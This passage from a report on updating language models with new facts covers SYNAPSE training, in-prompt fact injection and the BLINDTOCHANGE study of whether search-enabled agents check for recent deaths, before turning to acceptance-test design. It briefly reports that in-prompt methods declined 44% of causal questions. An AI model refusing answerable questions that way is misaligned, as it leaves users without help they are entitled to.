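| IKE, 32 retrieved facts | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 | 94.0 | 28.0 | 43.7 |
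| IKE, all 542 facts | 92.9 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 87.9 | 41.4 | 26.2 |
| SYNAPSE | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 | 73.5 | 35.0 | 83.0 |

SYNAPSE's advantage comes almost entirely from the causal questions. On multi-hop questions, both models did better with all 542 facts in the prompt than after SYNAPSE training. SYNAPSE was also worse at recalling single facts, mainly exact numbers. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt of the trained Llama raised its single-hop score to 98.5% and its multi-hop score to 54.8%, but lowered its causal score to 76.9%.

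The causal scores need some caution. The methods that put facts in the prompt declined to answer 44% of the causal questions, while SYNAPSE trains models not to decline. Part of its lead must therefore come from answering more often. A model could also answer some of these questions from general knowledge, since floods tend to have similar effects. Asking the untrained model the same questions, with an instruction to give its best guess, would show how many points a model can earn without knowing about the new events.

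Mixing in general data limited the damage to existing knowledge. On PopQA, a set of questions about both popular and obscure entities, Llama's score fell from 33.0% to 26.8% after training on the events alone, but only to 31.1% with the Tülu 3 data mixed in. A more sensitive test measured the loss on correct answers to 151 historical questions that were easy for the original model. The loss rose by 0.47 on average, so the typical probability of a correct token fell by more than a third. The loss rose on 69% of the questions, though a lower probability doesn't necessarily change the answer.

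In a smaller experiment with 100 false facts, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama only on questions whose answers had changed. It then answered 76% of new questions about the changes correctly, but its accuracy on questions about the same or similar entities whose answers should have stayed the same fell from 54% to 10%. When they added training questions with unchanged answers, the two scores were 77% and 52%. Training a model to apply new facts widely should therefore include examples that the new facts don't affect.

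### Whether agents with search look for changes

Web search might make this training unnecessary if models used it to look up the latest news. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether eight models with search do so. It used deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' cutoffs.

Each event has a direct question and an indirect one. For the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare, the direct question asks whether he is alive. The indirect one asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a book. The researchers kept an indirect question for a model only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the person in three answers out of three. They then switched search on and counted an answer as correct if it no longer recommended the person. These are the results with each developer's own search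 tool and a high reasoning effort:

| Model | Deaths: direct | Deaths: indirect | Left office: direct | Left office: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |

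Nearly all the models could find the news when asked about it directly, but several still recommended dead people when the question didn't mention the death. The median gap between direct and indirect questions about deaths was 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The true gap may be larger, because a model can leave someone out without learning of the death if its search results suggest other names. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released new models, which may do better.

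The models usually failed because they didn't check. Phukan and colleagues also gave every model the same search tool and recorded its queries. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least three quarters of the failures on questions about deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 made no searches with this tool on 68% of the indirect questions about deaths. When it made at least two searches, it was right 79% of the time, about as often as the other models.

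More reasoning effort raised indirect accuracy on deaths by an average of 28.1 points, and failures without a relevant search fell by 28.9 points, so almost all of the improvement came from running the search. The models were better at checking whether someone still held an office than whether someone had died, probably because officeholders change routinely.

Failing to search is much like failing to recall, since in both cases nothing in the question suggests that a fact has changed. Phukan and colleagues expect that telling the agent to verify everything its answer relies on would help, but would require too much checking, because every recommendation rests on many unstated assumptions. It would also miss some changes. In their example, a drought drives the animals away from a popular wildlife reserve. An agent planning a safari could confirm that the reserve is open and still send the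 user there.

They argue that updating the weights would complement search. Training a model on text about the drought could lead it to check for animals, even if it couldn't recall the details. Search would cover events since the last update. This is a sensible division of work, but they didn't test an updated model with search.

### What an acceptance test should include

Before releasing an updated model, a developer should ask about each important change in several ways. The pattern of right and wrong answers then shows what needs fixing. For the festival, the versions might be:

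| Version | Example | Likely problem if this is the first version to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, without answer options | How does the Edinburgh International Science Festival raise its money? | The model hasn't stored the fact, or can't retrieve it even with the name |
| Names the entity, asks for a consequence | Could our investment firm sponsor the Edinburgh International Science Festival? | The model doesn't believe the fact or can't reason from it |
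| Indirect | Which events does Baillie Gifford sponsor? | The model doesn't recall the fact without a cue |

The developer should also repeat every failed indirect question with the news article in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, the problem is storage or recall, and more varied training or training on multi-step questions may help. If it still fails, more training on the documents is unlikely to be enough.

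Phukan and colleagues' filter is worth copying because an indirect question is useful only if the original model reliably gives the outdated answer. The main score should be how often the updated model no longer gives that answer, since a good answer may never mention the change. Matching questions about unaffected entities are just as necessary, because otherwise a model could pass by leaving out every festival, including those that Baillie Gifford still supports.

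Sixty questions are too few for a release decision. If 80% of the answers are outdated, the margin of error is about 10 points with 60 questions and less than 6 with 200. The test should also use the search tool and reasoning effort that users will get, because both changed the results considerably.

If the model passes the direct questions but fails the indirect ones, a developer with only a few hundred changes can put a short list of them all in every prompt. The model then doesn't have to recall a fact or detect when a search is needed. SYNAPSE's multi-hop results suggest that this can work with even 542 facts, but the models used such a list poorly on causal questions, so this setup has to pass the same test.
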